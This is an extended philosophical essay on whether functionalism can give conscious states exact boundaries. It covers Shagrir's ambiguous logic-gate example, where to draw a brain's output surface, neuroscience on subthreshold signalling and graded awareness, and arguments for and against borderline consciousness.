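Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines which computation a device performs. If the device is part of a sensor whose low and middle outputs both represent apples, while its high outputs represent oranges, then low and middle count as the same output, and the dividing line is at 5 volts. If we move the sensor to surroundings in which its middle outputs represent oranges instead, the line moves to 2.5 volts, although nothing inside the sensor has changed. The computation would be the same if the outputs represented green and red things instead of apples and oranges, as long as the voltages were grouped in the same way.

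On this view, output alone doesn't settle which computational state a system is in. A functionalist could add content to the criterion, but content of this kind depends on the system's surroundings. Joe Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View* adapts an example from Dennett in which a vending machine accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Either coin switches on the same internal state, and what that state represents depends partly on which country the machine is in. Dewhurst concludes that such content exists only relative to an observer. Shagrir disagrees. Even if the content is objective, it would be odd if moving a brain to another country changed what its owner's pain felt like. Shagrir's claim is about classifying computations, and he doesn't say that experiences change in this way.

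Functionalists also risk circularity. They want to explain mental states through computational ones, so they can't assume that the computational states already have mental content. Shagrir answers that a theory can avoid the circle by explaining the content in non-mental terms too. That seems right, but the explanation of content would then have to provide the exact boundaries. If a middle voltage occurs with oranges 60 times in 100 and with apples the other 40, what it represents may be unclear.

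### Looking inside the device, or beyond it

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, denies that we have to choose between AND and OR. He defends a version of Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic view, on which a computing mechanism is a physical system that processes strings of digits. Digits are physical units whose type depends on how the mechanism's processors handle them. Shagrir's device distinguishes three types of digit. Dewhurst holds that a full table of the device's voltages is enough to identify the computation, and that "AND" and "OR" are descriptions people add later by merging two of the types.

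The most useful response for a defender of the output criterion is probably to list every kind of output that the device distinguishes. Each microstate then has one place in the resulting classification. Someone who wants an AND gate can still merge the low and middle outputs for their own purposes.

It is hard to decide how finely to sort physical events into outputs. Suppose one machine adds numbers using gates that distinguish two ranges of voltage, and another uses gates that distinguish three. Dewhurst accepts that they perform different computations, even though both add correctly. Shagrir points out that if we then discover that a gate also responds differently to 0–1 volts and 1.5–3 volts, we have to reclassify it again. If outputs vary continuously, we may have to keep reclassifying the gate indefinitely.

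Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, the argument might imply that no two systems ever perform the same computation, and he is unsure whether any non-arbitrary boundary separates the physical structure that matters from what doesn't. He suggests relying on experts, who could say, for example, that voltage matters and temperature doesn't. Experts on the heart and blood vessels make similar decisions when they treat two people's circulatory systems as equivalent. Relying on experts is good enough for medicine and engineering, but it doesn't answer Porter's complaint that somebody has to make such a decision.

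Coelho Mollo (2018), in *Functional individuation, mechanistic implementation*, defends another version of the mechanistic view. As Shagrir describes it, the computation depends on the device's functional profile, which replaces the three ranges of voltage with three classes, A, B and C. A device that ran on water pressure could have the same profile, so this version allows for multiple realisation, unlike a table of voltages. But a device with two stable levels still can't be equivalent to one with three. Coelho Mollo accepts this because the three-level device can carry out more logical functions. It is harder to accept in a theory of experience, because one extra stable level in one cell could put a brain in a different functional state even if the cell never used it.

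Piccinini looks at the larger system instead. In *Computation without Representation*, he argues that functional properties, not semantic ones, determine which computation a system performs. Suppose Shagrir's device controls an arm, and only high outputs move it. Low and middle outputs then have the same effect, so the device is an AND gate. This approach fits the output criterion well because it classifies each output by its effect.

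But suppose we look more closely and find that middle outputs move the arm a little and high outputs move it a lot. Shagrir notes that we now have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement. We could use reaching an apple as the test, but small movements might reach small apples. This resembles the regress Porter described for his orbiting masses, except that every event here can be perfectly definite, and the question each time is whether two events are of the same kind.

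Shagrir also describes a case in which classifying outputs by their effects gives a different answer from classifying them by their content. Middle and high outputs both represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. The OR gate explains how the system sorts oranges from apples, and the AND gate explains when the arm moves. If we want to explain the sorting, Shagrir would classify the outputs by their content. A defender of the output criterion would presumably classify them by whether they move the arm, but it is hard to see why an experience of an orange should depend on that choice.

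Frances Egan thinks nothing is left to decide. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir challenges her with the example of a gate connected to pressure sensors and an arm. In one arrangement, pressure on either side moves the arm, and we would explain this by calling the gate an OR gate. In the other, the arm moves only under pressure on both sides, and we would call the same gate an AND gate. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference lies in causal facts about the voltages the gate receives, not in what they represent. She argues that the gate's computational description is determinate once we have specified what the gate does at every voltage. That specification leaves out no physical fact about the gate. But a complete table for Shagrir's three-range device contains both the AND grouping and the OR grouping, so it doesn't determine which of them a mental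 state would depend on.

### Two computations, two minds?

We could also accept that the device performs both computations at once. In the passages that Shagrir quotes, Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter might have more than one mind, and gives the example of a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs.

Shagrir describes a more troubling case, in which the two minds share every part. It uses a device that gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if at least one is low, and a middle output otherwise. The device is an AND gate whether we count the middle level as 0 or as 1. But if both inputs and the output are at the middle level, say 3 volts, the device turns two 0s into a 0 under the first choice and two 1s into a 1 under the second. Suppose an engineer could build a whole computer from such devices, and that running the right program is enough to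 produce a mind. The computer might then run two copies of one program in different states, so that one mind sees a ball as wholly red and the other sees it as wholly blue.

Shagrir thinks this makes it less plausible that computation is sufficient for a mind. The output criterion can still be exact, however, because each way of sorting the outputs gives an exact functional state. The computer is in two exact states rather than one vague state, so even if it has two minds, that doesn't support Porter's charge of inexactness. But the criterion no longer assigns each microstate to exactly one functional state.

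A functionalist can't deal with every borderline case this way. Shagrir's two lines are at voltages where the device starts to behave differently. Nothing comparable need happen at each of the 402 possible thresholds in Porter's example of the flash of red, so they don't give us 402 computations or support the suggestion that every threshold is correct and has its own mind.

### What could count as an output in every mind?

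The outputs of the devices discussed so far are obviously voltages, but a general theory of mind has to say what counts as an output in people, animals, machines and anything else that might have a mind. Block argues in *Troubles with Functionalism* that every available description of outputs either excludes some minds or includes things that have none. He calls the first fault chauvinism and the second liberalism.

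If outputs are movements of arms and legs, a snake-like creature has none, however intelligent it is. If they are impulses in motor neurons, the theory excludes all machines. Block also imagines creatures that communicate and handle objects by emitting strong magnetic fields. We could write a separate description for each species and join them with "or", but the resulting list wouldn't show what creatures in pain have in common, and it would leave out possible creatures that never exist. Functionalists reject such lists when physicalists use them to define pain.

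We could instead number the outputs and say nothing else about them. Anything would then have your mental states if its inputs, internal states and outputs caused one another in the same pattern as yours. Block imagines a rich sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until its credits, debits and other financial quantities follow the pattern of his own mind. These quantities can be as contrived as he likes, such as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block thinks the economy obviously wouldn't have a mind. Numbering the outputs also doesn't settle whether 3 volts from the voltage device counts as output 1 or output 2.

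Putnam argued in 1988 that abstract descriptions fit almost anything. Suppose an automaton without inputs or outputs alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through seven different physical states between 12:00 and 12:06. If we define A as "the first, third, fifth or seventh of these states" and B as "the second, fourth or sixth", the rock has gone through the automaton's sequence. Shagrir explains that Putnam's proof doesn't extend directly to automata with particular physical inputs and outputs, which a rock lacks. But Putnam thought that anything with the right physical inputs and outputs would then realise every program that could connect them, so functionalism would collapse into behaviourism. Chalmers replied, much as Block did about the bucket of water, that a real implementation must also be able to make the transitions that don't occur on a given occasion. He added that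 a mind probably requires an automaton whose states have many interacting parts. Very few physical systems would meet both conditions. Shagrir accepts this reply, but argues that an engineer could use devices like his to build a system that implements two complex automata at once.

Block doubts that any physical description of outputs is more general than "arm movement" but less general than "output 1". He gives the example of a person burned so badly that they can communicate only through their brain's electrical activity. An exciting thought produces a pattern that other people read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces one they read as a dash, so the brain has become part of the output device. Block argues that if multiple realisation rules out a single physical description of a mental state, it also rules out a single physical description of outputs, because the things that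 realise mental states can also serve as outputs. Functionalists also cannot describe outputs in mental terms, such as "punching the offending person", because they want to define mental states without using mental terms.

Block presents this as a challenge to functionalists, not as a conclusive refutation. It is also a problem about generality, because a criterion for human beings alone could perhaps use human outputs. But Porter's first premise covers every physically possible arrangement of particles, including gradual steps from a human being to a creature that communicates by magnetism. A criterion that applied only to human outputs would need an exact boundary between human beings and everything else.

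### Where the brain stops

Output is whatever a system passes on to things outside it, so even for a human being, we have to know where the system ends. In Piccinini's example, the output is a voltage if the arm is outside the system and a movement if the arm is part of it. In the second case, two voltages that move the arm in the same way no longer count as different outputs. Block suggests that a functionalist who relies on scientific psychology could use that science to draw a principled line between the inside and the outside of an organism. But a principled line may still have borderline cases, like the line between day and night.

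Pelczar, who thinks mental properties depend only on a brain's inputs and outputs, defines a brain's input surface as the parts that the outside world influences directly, and its output surface as the parts that influence the outside world directly. These surfaces don't have to be on the outside of the brain, and they would still exist if the brain had no body, just as a radio has an antenna even if it never receives a signal.

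Pelczar notices that this definition is too broad, because Pluto's gravity acts directly on every brain cell, and every brain cell's gravity acts on Pluto. He therefore counts only influences that depend on the parts being in a brain. This excludes Pluto, which would pull on a cell in a laboratory dish in the same way.

However, it may not exclude Block's burned patient. A scalp electrode detects the combined activity of many cells, mostly pyramidal cells in the cortex. These cells affect the electrode because they are active together in an organised brain, so their influence seems to depend on belonging to one. Pelczar counts pyramidal cells as part of the brain's internal wiring, but by his own definition many of them also appear to be on its output surface. He could require a stronger or more direct influence, but strength varies by degree, so he would have to say how much is enough.

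The definition leaves other boundaries open. By "brain", Pelczar means the part of a person that governs the body, which he says is plausibly the central nervous system "or some sizable portion thereof". The central nervous system includes the spinal cord. If the cord counts as part of the brain, the output surface contains the spinal cells that send signals to the muscles; otherwise the surface is higher up, where signals leave for the cord. Pelczar acknowledges that connections between the brain and the body can also change over time, but he sets this complication aside. While a new connection is growing, there may be no exact moment when a cell joins the surface.

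Where we draw the output surface matters for the output criterion because it can change which states are equivalent. Suppose two brain states would always produce the same signals in the motor neurons, but one would produce a slightly different pattern at the scalp. They are the same functional state if only motor neurons count as the output surface, but different states if the cells that produce the scalp pattern count too. We could count every physical influence as output, including gravity, but then almost no two brains would ever be in the same state. The choice of surface matters little for Pelczar's purpose, which is to distinguish theories on which a brain's internal wiring matters from those on which it doesn't.

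## Can the states in between be left out of account?

Many of the problems with outputs come from intermediate states, such as a latch near its balance point or a transistor with 569 electrons. A working computer hardly ever gets stuck in one. Someone who debated Porter on a web forum argued that functionalists can therefore ignore such states, and this is probably the best repair of the output criterion so far.

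### Classifying only some microstates

Porter assumed that a computational description must assign a computational state to every microstate in Σ, the set of all the microstates a system could be in. The commenter replied that it only needs a function *f* from some subset of Σ, called Σ′, to the states of a machine M. Let φ(σ) be the microstate that physics produces one step after σ, under the conditions in which we want to use the description. Let T(*s*) be the state that M enters after state *s*. (If the machine takes inputs, φ and T depend on those too.) The description then has to meet three conditions:

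1. If σ is in Σ′, then φ(σ) is also in Σ′.
2. Each microstate in Σ′ has exactly one computational state *f*(σ), though many microstates may share the same one.
3. For every σ in Σ′, *f*(φ(σ)) = T(*f*(σ)).

The third condition means that we get the same answer whether we let the microstate evolve physically and then classify the result, or classify the microstate first and then look up the next state in the machine table. Suppose a circuit flips one of Porter's transistors between 0 and 1 at every step, and the transistor always holds either 0 to 50 electrons or 950 to 1,000. If it now holds 20 electrons, it might hold 985 at the next step, which *f* classifies as a 1. If we classify first, *f* classifies 20 electrons as a 0, and the machine table lists 1 as the state after 0. If the circuit sometimes left the transistor with 600 electrons, the first condition would fail.

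The commenter also requires Σ′ to consist of separate regions with wide gaps between them. Each region corresponds to a different computational state.

This avoids the need to choose a dividing line, because a line at 300 electrons and a line at 700 sort every count the transistor ever has in the same way. The islands also provide the discrete outputs that the argument for the output criterion requires, as long as each island produces its own kind of output. Buridan's principle doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an unbroken range of starting points, and a continuous process can take everything on one island to 0 and everything on another to 1. On this proposal, the version of Shagrir's device with gaps between its voltage ranges has three states, because each of its three ranges is an island, and we can't merge two of them to get an AND gate or an OR gate.

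The conditions do not fix exactly where the islands end. A description that covered only 0 to 49 and 951 to 1,000 electrons might also meet the conditions. This is fairly harmless, since the two descriptions agree about every count they both classify.

The minimum width of a channel is harder to specify. An isolated latch meets all three conditions if Σ′ contains every initial offset except zero, but then the channel is a single point, and the slightest noise can push the latch across it. The commenter answers that the more easily a system can drift from its islands into its channels, the less we should describe it as a computer. Being a computer is then a matter of degree, so if only computers are conscious, Porter can ask exactly to what degree something must be a computer to be conscious.

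### A brain hit by cosmic rays

Porter also objects to leaving out a range of intermediate states. He argues that this still relies on an exact boundary, because one continuous range of states has to stop where the excluded range begins. But describing only the states in Σ′ doesn't imply that anything changes at its edge, just as drawing a map of France doesn't imply that the land ends at the border.

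His more serious objection is that a theory of consciousness has to cover every physically possible state, however rare. The commenter's example is a burst of cosmic rays that knocks someone's brain into a random microstate in one of the channels. In most such microstates the brain would be inert and have no experience, but in some it might be conscious, and the computational description doesn't cover those.

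The commenter replied that if we expected this to happen, we shouldn't model the brain as a computer. At best it would be a computer in which a single microscopic change sometimes produces a different experience, which would make it more like a bowl of soup. Since it doesn't happen, we needn't worry.

That answer is good enough for engineering, but functionalism is a theory of what it is to be in pain, and its truth can't depend on how often cosmic rays hit people. Water is H<sub>2</sub>O even in places that nobody will ever visit. If pain is a computational state, a brain in a channel isn't in pain, because it isn't in any computational state. A functionalist could accept this and say that nothing in a channel is conscious. Experience would then stop at the edge of an island, so the edge would need an exact location. But if some states in the channels are conscious, a conscious state doesn't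 have to be a computational state. The functionalist can escape this choice only by denying that there is always a fact about whether a brain is conscious.

The commenter later granted that a final theory should give an answer for every physically possible state, though with less certainty than Porter.

The example is awkward for Porter too. Everything we know about how definite experience is comes from working brains, and nobody has ever described an experience from the middle of a channel. His premise that there is an exact fact about such cases therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

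How much the repair achieves therefore depends on what we want from a theory of consciousness. A theory that matched the states of working brains to experiences could be exact throughout Σ′ and imply nothing about anything outside it. By Porter's standards, it could be incomplete without being false, and it would satisfy most neuroscientists. But it wouldn't show that experiences *are* computational states, because that identity would have to hold in rare cases too.

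Some of the missing cases are ordinary. Every brain grows from a single cell and eventually dies. If an adult's brain has islands of the required kind, it acquired them at some point in its growth, and before that it was in microstates outside Σ′.

### How computers keep out of the channels

Real computers pass through intermediate states constantly. As Lamport explains, a memory register represents each bit by a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the voltage has to cross the gap whenever the bit changes. This does no harm because the rest of the computer never reads the register during a change. The first condition is therefore true of a computer only if we count a whole clock cycle as one step and ignore what happens in between. Ignoring it would be harder to justify for a conscious computer, because Porter could ask what the computer experiences, if anything, while its bits are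 changing.

The arrangement fails when signals come from outside the computer. A keyboard or disk drive can set a flag at any moment to signal the computer, which may check the flag just as it is changing. As with the latch, waiting longer reduces the risk, so the computer can, for example, decide whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of after the current one. Lamport mentions a similar problem in converting continuous signals, such as video, into digital ones.

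These problems arise constantly in brains. Brains have no central clock to signal to each neuron when its neighbours have settled, and light and sound reach the sense organs at arbitrary moments and in continuously varying amounts. Lamport suggests that perception consists largely of discrete decisions about continuous inputs, as when we recognise a pattern of light as a chair, a table or a dog.

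### Voltages too small to fire a neuron

A neuron's closest equivalent to a register's two ranges is firing and not firing. In the traditional picture, voltage changes below the firing threshold die out before they get far along the axon, so they don't affect other neurons.

Kamiya (2022), in *Modeling analysis of subthreshold voltage signaling along hippocampal mossy fiber axons*, explains that voltage changes too small to trigger a nerve impulse can still travel a substantial distance along some axons. Researchers have observed this in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, and in the cerebral cortex. When such a change reaches the end of the axon, it can affect how much neurotransmitter the neuron releases to signal the next cell. Kamiya rebuilt Alle and Geiger's computer model of this process and extended it to study the effects on nerve impulses and transmitter release.

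*Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission* (Zbili and Debanne, 2019) reviews the evidence that the height and width of an impulse depend on the voltage before it, and that this changes the strength of the signal to the next cell. Biologists discovered the effect in invertebrates and later confirmed it in mammals. An earlier review, *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential* (Zbili, Rama and Debanne, 2016), argued that researchers had greatly underestimated its contribution.

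In *Presynaptic hyperpolarization induces a fast analogue modulation of spike-evoked transmission*, Rama, Zbili and colleagues (2015) recorded from the cell body and axon of a neuron at the same time. They found that a brief drop in voltage can strengthen the signal when the cell fires, even though the drop takes the cell further from firing. It lets sodium channels in the axon recover, and these channels control the size of the next impulse.

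The change also doesn't have to be large or long. *Analogue signaling of somatodendritic synaptic activity to axon enhances GABA release* (2023) reports that brief fluctuations of about 10 millivolts, similar to those that ordinary incoming signals cause, affect transmitter release from certain cells in the cerebellum. The shape of the impulse stayed the same in this case, so some other mechanism must be responsible. Some cells in the retina release transmitter without firing.

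These findings are a problem for any *f* that only records which neurons are firing. Take two microstates in which the same neurons fire, but one neuron's voltage before firing differs by 10 millivolts. That neuron may release a different amount of transmitter in each. If the receiving cell is close to its own threshold, it may fire in only one case. The two microstates would then share a computational state but lead to different ones, which breaks the third condition.

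We could make *f* record the voltages as well. But voltages below the threshold vary smoothly, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they fall into separate ranges, so *f* would again need a cut-off that somebody had to choose.

However, these experiments concern individual connections between neurons. They don't show how often a difference of a few millivolts matters in a circuit of many thousands of cells, where it may average out. Brains could still have separate regions on a larger scale, even if their neurons don't.

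### Does a sound suddenly become conscious?

If conscious perception switches on abruptly, the brain states in which someone hears a faint sound may be separate from those in which they don't. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 20 listeners. The researchers played French vowels in continuous noise, at levels ranging from inaudible to clearly audible, and recorded brain activity with 64 scalp electrodes. In some sessions the listeners identified each vowel and rated its audibility on a continuous scale. In others they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks.

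The average response can't show whether perception switches on. If half of the faint vowels produce a strong response and half produce none, the average is the same as if every vowel produces a medium response. The researchers therefore looked at how much the responses varied from trial to trial. If perception does switch on, the variation should be greatest near the threshold of hearing, where strong and weak responses are mixed, and smaller for clearly audible or clearly inaudible vowels.

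The variation had no such peak until roughly 250 milliseconds after a vowel. For most of the period between 250 and 700 milliseconds, the researchers estimated a probability above 95% that a model with two distinct levels of activity was the best one for more listeners than either of its rivals. The audibility ratings also formed two groups, one around 0% and the other above 50%. When listeners didn't hear a vowel, their activity stayed close to its level in silence, however strong the vowel was.

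Sergent and colleagues could also use the two-level model to predict which faint vowels a listener would report hearing, without training it on any reports. Given a random pair of trials, one heard and one unheard, the model would rank the heard trial as the more likely to have been heard more than 75% of the time.

The switch doesn't seem to come from deciding what to report. When the listeners had no task involving the sounds, one of the usual late brain responses disappeared, but other late activity remained and still showed two levels. At random moments in these sessions, the researchers asked the listeners what was on their minds. The listeners named the sound 19% of the time, and brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the sound predicted these answers better than chance.

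This is good evidence for something like two regions, but the separate-regions proposal also requires that no cases fall between them. Sergent and colleagues counted a vowel as heard if its rating was above 30% because that was the low point between the two groups, and a low point can still contain cases. The higher level of activity also rises with the strength of the vowel, so "heard" covers a continuous range. Even a perfectly sharp switch between hearing and not hearing would not settle how loud a heard vowel sounds. Porter's example of two shades of red concerned differences of this kind, between one experience and another.

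A 2017 study of vision, *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, found a pattern closer to islands and channels. When the brain's state before a stimulus differed only slightly, its slow activity still converged on the same path. Large differences could put it on a different path, on which the person processed the stimulus unconsciously. An island should absorb small disturbances in this way, but the study doesn't show an empty channel between the small differences and the large ones.

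Other experiments suggest that awareness comes in degrees. In *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* (2024), people rated how clearly they saw a stimulus while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. A model in which brain activity varied gradually with the ratings predicted the recordings for most of the time after the stimulus, and for most of the trial it did significantly better than a model in which each rating had its own distinct pattern. The second model predicted the recordings only between about 100 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus. This period overlaps with the one in which Sergent and colleagues found two levels, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

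*Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity* (2024) examined a response in the auditory cortex that usually accompanies awareness of a sound. If awareness had a threshold, this response should be absent whenever a listener misses a tone. The data didn't fit that prediction well, and supported a model in which awareness of faint tones shades continuously into unawareness. The paper also notes that a model with two levels of activity need not include a threshold, and that without one it also predicts a continuous transition. So even if Sergent and colleagues are right about the two levels, there may be no exact point at which a listener becomes aware of a tone.

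The answer may also depend on what else someone is doing. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* reports that people's awareness of the general content of a scene was more graded when a second task was more demanding. The paper rejects the view that visual awareness is always all-or-none, but it doesn't claim to decide between discrete and continuous theories. If the result is right, the regions that brain states fall into, if there are any, can be better separated in one task than in another.

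*Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024) lists studies of vision on both sides of the question of whether intermediate states exist. The studies are hard to compare, partly because some asked people to rate their awareness on a 3-point scale and others used 7 or 21 points. Current evidence doesn't show that brain states fall into separate groups with nothing in between, and most of these methods couldn't detect a narrow range of intermediate states anyway.

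### Can we separate the program from the brain?

Euan McLean's *Is the mind a program?* (2024) gives a more general reason to doubt that brains meet the third condition. McLean argues against the claim that an ordinary computer on Earth could produce the same conscious experience as a particular brain by simulating it in real time, without simulating every molecule. This would require a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, contains every detail of the experience, and is *causally closed*. A description is causally closed if its present state and any inputs are enough to predict its next state, without the details it leaves out. Causal closure is essentially what the third condition requires.

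Computers have descriptions of this kind because people want to run the same program on different machines. McLean argues that evolution had no such reason to separate the brain's program from its hardware, since a brain runs only one mind. Separation also wastes energy. Chips whose hardware closely matches their software can be 10,000 times as efficient as general-purpose ones. Finally, natural selection builds new mechanisms out of whatever is already there. McLean compares it to a hurried programmer who adds each new feature by inserting lines all over the existing code, until no part works independently of the rest.

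*Is the mind a program?* uses ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, as its main biological example. ATP also carries signals between cells called astrocytes, which influence neurons. Outside the cell, it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and helps make us sleepy. Inside the cell, it is a source of another molecule that can change a neuron's response in less than a second. A simulation that used only the average amount of ATP might therefore get the neurons' firing wrong. But the movement of ATP depends on temperature, electric fields and other factors, so a simulation that included it would need to include those as well.

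Rafael Harth, commenting on McLean's post, suggested that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, because the brain has enough redundancy to perform the same functions without it. Harth thought McLean needed to show that some such mechanism plays a major computational role, and McLean replied that with so many candidates, at least one probably matters. Another commenter, Seth Herd, who had worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, still largely believed that neurons' signals to one another are what matter for the mind. Herd argued that if consciousness depended on all those molecular interactions, we would lose it whenever we entered a magnetic field or our body salts were slightly out of balance.

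Herd's argument is convincing about whether someone is conscious at all, but weaker about exactly what they experience, since a slight change in body chemistry could alter an experience without ending it. Another reader, Nate Showell, pointed out that people can sometimes see a single photon, so an event in one molecule can affect what someone sees. A functionalist can accept this example fairly easily, because the eye either absorbs a photon or doesn't, and a description could include that as a discrete input. Smooth changes in voltage or chemical concentration are harder to include.

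Charlie Steiner objected that even ordinary computers aren't causally closed, citing a laptop with faulty wiring that no abstract description of the laptop would mention. McLean agreed that perfect closure is impossible and that closure comes in degrees, and claimed only that brains are less closed than people expect. This concession weakens the case against simulating minds, because a good enough approximation might be sufficient. But it doesn't help the output criterion, because if even a laptop follows its machine table only approximately, nothing strictly meets the third condition, and we have to decide how much error to allow.

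Steven Byrnes argued that McLean was asking for the wrong kind of sameness. Suppose the manager of an apartment building secretly flips a coin and sets the thermostat to either 20°C or 20.1°C. The difference changes transmitter release at a few of a tenant's synapses, and the tenant's thoughts gradually take a different course. We would say that the tenant has the same mind either way. Similarly, a video game can run on two kinds of chip that round numbers differently. The same sequence of button presses will eventually lead to different results on each, but it is obviously the same game.

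McLean answered that random noise like this wasn't the problem, but that a description fails if small-scale details systematically affect what the brain does, so that we can't replace them with an average or with other random numbers. In a later post, *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean reported going from about 80% confidence in computational functionalism to about 30%. McLean acknowledged, however, that the post's arguments have much less force against the weaker claims that a simulated brain would have a *similar* experience, or some experience.

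Byrnes seems to be right that small random differences don't turn someone into a different person, and that a simulation doesn't have to reproduce them. But the output criterion was supposed to settle exactly which experience someone has, and "the same kind of experience" is not exact. Suppose one synapse releases slightly more transmitter in the warmer room. If we leave the transmitter out of our description, we have to treat the tenant's experience at that moment as exactly the same in both rooms. If we include it, we have to say how much more transmitter would make the experience a different one.

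## Does a conscious state need an exact boundary?

The output criterion is an attempt to make functional states exact. A functionalist could instead ask why they need to be exact. The inexactness charge depends on a conflict between three claims:

1. Conscious states have exact boundaries.
2. Functional states do not have exact boundaries.
3. Conscious states are functional states.

These three claims can't all be true. Porter accepts claims 1 and 2 and rejects functionalism. A defender of the output criterion keeps functionalism by denying claim 2. But a functionalist who denies claim 1 can accept that functional states have blurred boundaries, and then doesn't need the output criterion.

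Claim 2 would also be false if epistemicism were true. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that every vague word has an exact boundary but nobody can find out where it is. On this view, a single hair does make the difference between being bald and not, and one of the 402 possible thresholds for Porter's flash of red is correct. This removes the contradiction without appealing to output. However, epistemicists usually say that the way people use a word somehow fixes its boundary, and it is hard to believe that our habits of speech determine whether person 417 sees red.

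### Four kinds of inexactness

People who say that consciousness is or isn't exact may have any of four things in mind:

- **Vague content.** Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, points out that you can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles.
- **Degrees of intensity.** A pain can be strong or faint.
- **Borderline presence.** There may be no fact about whether a creature is having any experience.
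- **A borderline difference.** Someone may definitely be having an experience, while there is no fact about which of two experiences it is.

Vague content is compatible with claim 1, because you definitely have the experience of picturing the hen. Degrees of intensity are also compatible with it. Simon's *Vagueness and Zombies* compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all. Only borderline presence or borderline differences would make claim 1 false.

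Vagueness in an experience is easy to confuse with vagueness in the words for it. Simon accepts that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. But the person may be feeling something specific that neither word fits well, just as turquoise is a specific colour that is neither clearly blue nor clearly green. Porter makes the same distinction when he says that he is always having a specific experience, however vague his description of it, and he warns against using a good kind of vagueness to hide a bad kind.

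### Why an experience might have to be exact

Porter compares an experience to an unmeasured electron. We might say that the electron has one position, that it has several positions in different worlds, or that it has no position at all. He thinks all of these make sense, but that it makes no sense to say the electron has a position but no particular one. Similarly, anyone having an experience must be having a particular one, even if they don't notice all its details.

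This is convincing about people who are definitely having an experience. But someone who believes in borderline presence says that there is no fact about whether a half-anaesthetised patient is having an experience, not that the patient is having an experience of no particular kind. Porter finds this absurd too. He accepts vague concepts of crowds and clouds because nobody thinks that every situation either contains or lacks an essence of crowd, whereas he thinks consciousness is definitely there. But the Himalayas are also definitely there, even though no exact line separates them from the plains.

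Many others share Porter's feeling that consciousness must be different. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Michael Tye, describes the feeling that a creature such as an earthworm is either conscious or not, even when we can't tell which.

Michael Antony developed this feeling into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). To understand "bald" as vague, we must be able to imagine a series of heads with less and less hair, with borderline cases in the middle. Antony thinks we can't imagine a similar series for "conscious" because nothing corresponds to the hairs. Having a point of view doesn't, since anything with a point of view is already conscious. Physical structure doesn't either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't include a theory of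 which physical structures matter.

Simon's argument is similar but relies on different premises:

1. Every borderline case of a word has a description that shows a fully competent speaker what makes it borderline.
2. No physical or functional description can do this for the word "conscious", because zombies are conceivable.
3. No other available description does it either.
4. So the word "conscious" has no borderline cases.

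Simon calls the descriptions in premise 1 positive characterisations. Among ordinary European men, "is 5 feet 10 inches" positively characterises a borderline case of "tall". The description "is a borderline case of 'tall'" doesn't count, because it doesn't explain why the case is borderline.

Premise 2 relies on zombies, which are physically like conscious people but have no experiences. If we can coherently conceive of them, nobody can work out from a physical description alone that something isn't a zombie. Suppose that "has a brain in which 417 molecules take part" were a positive characterisation of a borderline case of "conscious". A competent speaker could then infer that a person who fits this description is not definitely without experience, and so is not definitely a zombie. The conceivability of zombies rules out this kind of inference.

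For premise 3, Simon considers descriptions such as falling asleep, or listening to quieter and quieter sounds until you aren't sure whether you heard anything. He answers that these are all consistent with an exact cut-off whose location we don't know. Other descriptions rely on another borderline case that we would still have to describe. For example, if we describe someone who definitely feels either pain or nothing, but it is vague which, we would still have to characterise a borderline case of feeling pain that doesn't involve feeling something else.

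The argument requires only that zombies be conceivable, not that they be possible. Functionalists who treat their theory as a definition of mental words, as Lewis did, can reply that zombies aren't even conceivable, since anything that plays the pain role is in pain by definition. Functionalists who think that someone has to discover what pain is, as chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, can't give this reply, so they have to reject premise 1 or premise 3.

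Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish everything Porter needs. Simon denies only that "conscious" is vague, and leaves open whether it is indeterminate for some other reason, such as quantum indeterminacy. He also does not argue against borderline differences between experiences.

### The case for borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or an exact line separates conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He finds it hard to believe that nothing is conscious (eliminativism) or that everything is (panpsychism), and he thinks most people who hold these views still have to choose between an exact line and borderline cases. For example, a panpsychist who believes that every electron is conscious has to decide whether every pair of electrons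 is also conscious as a pair. If every set of particles is conscious, however scattered, then each particle in your body belongs to something like 10<sup>10<sup>79</sup></sup> conscious systems. If only some sets are, the panpsychist has to say where the line is.

An exact boundary between conscious and nonconscious states is difficult to reconcile with the leading scientific theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes across the brain, such as memory, speech and planning. But the theory gives no reason to expect an exact minimum for how many processes must have access to the information, or for how long. Theories that require flexible learning or self-representation have the same problem, because creatures can have more or less of either.

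A gradual cause can have a sudden effect, as when cooling water turns to ice. Schwitzgebel points out that freezing isn't instantaneous either, and that many properties of water change together when it freezes. He sees no evidence that this kind of joint change always happens when people fall asleep, wake up or go under anaesthetic. Fetal development and the range of animal species don't seem to contain a point where many properties change together either. If consciousness switched on abruptly while memory, attention and behaviour stayed almost the same, it would have almost no effect on anything, and we would have little evidence of when it was present.

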